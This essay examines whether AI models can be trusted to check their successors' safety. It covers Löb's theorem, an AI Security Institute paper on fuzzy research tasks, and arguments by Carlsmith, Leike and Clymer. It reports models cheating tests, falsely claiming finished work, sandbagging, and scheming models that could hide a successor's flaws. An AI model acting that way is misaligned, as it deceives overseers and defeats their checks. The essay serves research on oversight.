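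Recovery is probably more likely if the checking model made honest mistakes, because its successor's flaws remain in place for others to find, whereas a scheming model could use its role to hide them. Anthropic gives a related reason to work on sabotage and sandbagging soon: if developers come to rely on automated safety research, the models that could sabotage or sandbag would be running the first projects that matter.

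### Proving that a successor is safe

If a model could *prove* that its successor was safe, failure rates wouldn't build up in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this possibility in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A *tiling* agent approves successors built on the same pattern as itself, much as identical tiles cover a floor.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Because the successor will act only if it has a proof in T that its action is safe, the agent would like to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe.

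That conclusion needs the principle that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement S, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. The agent can therefore use the principle only for individual actions that T already proves safe. It can't give blanket approval to whatever the successor may later prove, even though that was the reason for building one.

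Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which S is a contradiction. The statement "if T proves S, then S is true" then means that T is consistent, and T can prove this only if it also proves the contradiction.

Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle:

- **Use a weaker system for the successor.** A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, as when set theory with extra axioms vouches for Lean's logic. But each generation then reasons in a weaker system than the last, and in the simplest version the supply of weaker systems runs out.
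- **Arrange the systems so that they never run out.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe constructions of this kind. Designs that allow unlimited trust in successors can run into the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent puts off pressing a button forever because it can always prove that a later agent will press it.
- **Replace proof with probability.** *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that learns to trust its own future estimates without proving them right. The procedure is far too slow to use.
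- **Check every proof.** Löb's theorem blocks only approval in advance. If the successor hands over each proof before it acts, the old agent or a small proof checker can check it, at the cost of checking everything.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a company from relying on a trained model, because such models don't act only on what they can prove, and people accept or reject them based on test results. The theorem matters to anyone who hopes that one initial proof could cover every later generation. Trained models have only a loosely analogous problem. If two generations reason in the same way, the older one is likely to approve mistakes in the newer one that it would make itself.

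### Research that misleads without sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from May 2026, considers a chain in which each generation of agents helps human researchers study how to make the next one safe. Agent N and the researchers combine their findings into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. The paper argues that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if Agent N isn't scheming.

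The main reason is that the research involves *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem isn't fuzzy, and deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding what an experiment on a small model with a planted flaw implies about a much stronger model is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Researchers can't avoid such judgements, because they can't safely give Agent N+1 a real chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much they can infer from the results.

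Training on reviewers' approval doesn't remove the errors that reviewers miss, like the time-zone errors in the payment company's patches, and some of these may be mistakes that few people would make. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. Later agents might rely on arguments that people can't follow at all.

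Models already misreport difficult work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment if they share a false assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, and they run ten studies, each of which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes 30% of the time. Agent N+1 passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the chance that it is scheming drops to about one in 700,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would let any scheming model pass, it drops only to about one in 41. That 10% is hard to estimate, because the assumption may be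 one that nobody has noticed.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether, a supposed medium for light, after experiments failed to detect it. The Institute's paper argues that alignment research can't safely rely on this process, because developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This argument is strong for the first catastrophic failure but weaker for the years before it. For example, developers noticed that several models from early 2025 cheated on tests or lied, and later versions did so less.

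The paper describes two ways to train agents for these tasks, both of which have problems. Developers can train an agent on similar tasks that are easier to check, but they need to tell whether the skill carries over. Or they can use methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling to split a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces will still be hard to judge, though, and current methods don't provide a way to recombine uncertain answers that are correlated. The paper suggests experimenting on tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't, and on finished research projects that the agents haven't seen.

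### The case for handing over

Supporters of automated safety research reply that developers don't have to supervise a superintelligence directly. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues for first building what he calls, following Leike, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence unaided should think they could build the MVP too. The MVP would then speed up the rest of the work.

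People can keep checking under this approach, which Carlsmith distinguishes from "hand-off", where people no longer contribute anything meaningful to safety. He also notes that people judge work partly by how it was produced. A manager whose review would catch accidental bugs, but not deliberately hidden ones, can still rely on an employee's code if there is good evidence that the employee isn't trying to hide any. Similarly, developers who could rule out scheming would not need such strong checks on the research itself.

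His plan is to automate the research that experiments or mathematics can test, then use it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. He accepts that evaluation may fail for conceptual research, where people have little to go on except thinking about it. The Institute's paper adds that even a routine experiment involves judgements about what to test and how to read the result. Automating experiments should still help, since researchers could test many more oversight methods against known answers.

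In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike writes that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He is optimistic partly because the models Anthropic released in autumn 2025 did much better than those from May in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect. It also relies on two models to vouch for the one being audited.

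Leike concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what current models produce. Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, and didn't really know why. He suggests trying to work around this by letting models try many ideas, picking out the interesting results and having models replicate them repeatedly. A reader replied under the essay that closely related models would repeat one another's mistakes. The reader added that every step involves judgement, including the choice of which patterns to report, so nobody can check that judgement separately.

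Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, compares AI agents with the people they would replace, who also make mistakes and may be careless or disloyal. He thinks developers should hand over once the agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than those people, though he expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation nudges the ball, but it rolls back if the nudges are small and the agents correct their mistakes. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope, called the "Basin of Good Deference", that the first AIs needn't be perfect because they would work on improving their own alignment and wisdom.

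In terms of the earlier calculation, this claim means that the chance of recovery is high. That may be true for agents that want to find their own faults and don't all share the same ones. But nobody has measured that chance, and agents that are copies of one model all share the same faults.

### What laboratories have already handed over

According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work. It also ran routine evaluations and training mostly by itself, did most of the transcript reading, and audited other models for bad behaviour. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

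Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), a news article, places this kind of help on the lowest of four levels of automation, where people design the procedure and AI carries out parts of it. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. METR's investigators and Philipp also delegated most of their work to AI agents, but they still chose the questions and decided what evidence would settle them. The Institute's paper describes a later stage in which agents would propose research directions and write safety assessments, while people reviewed the results much as a funding body does.

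The alignment researchers whom the site Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough. So there is no accepted test even for the first premise, that people can establish that some first model is trustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward.

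Developers could test the second premise on past models. They could ask a model from 2024 to assess one from 2025, then compare its verdict with the flaws people have since documented. The older model's training data would contain no reports of those flaws, so it couldn't simply repeat them. Running this test on many pairs, with increasing gaps in ability, would show how much more capable the newer model can be before the older one can no longer assess it reliably. The test would be less informative about models that hide their flaws deliberately, since past models were probably not very good at that.
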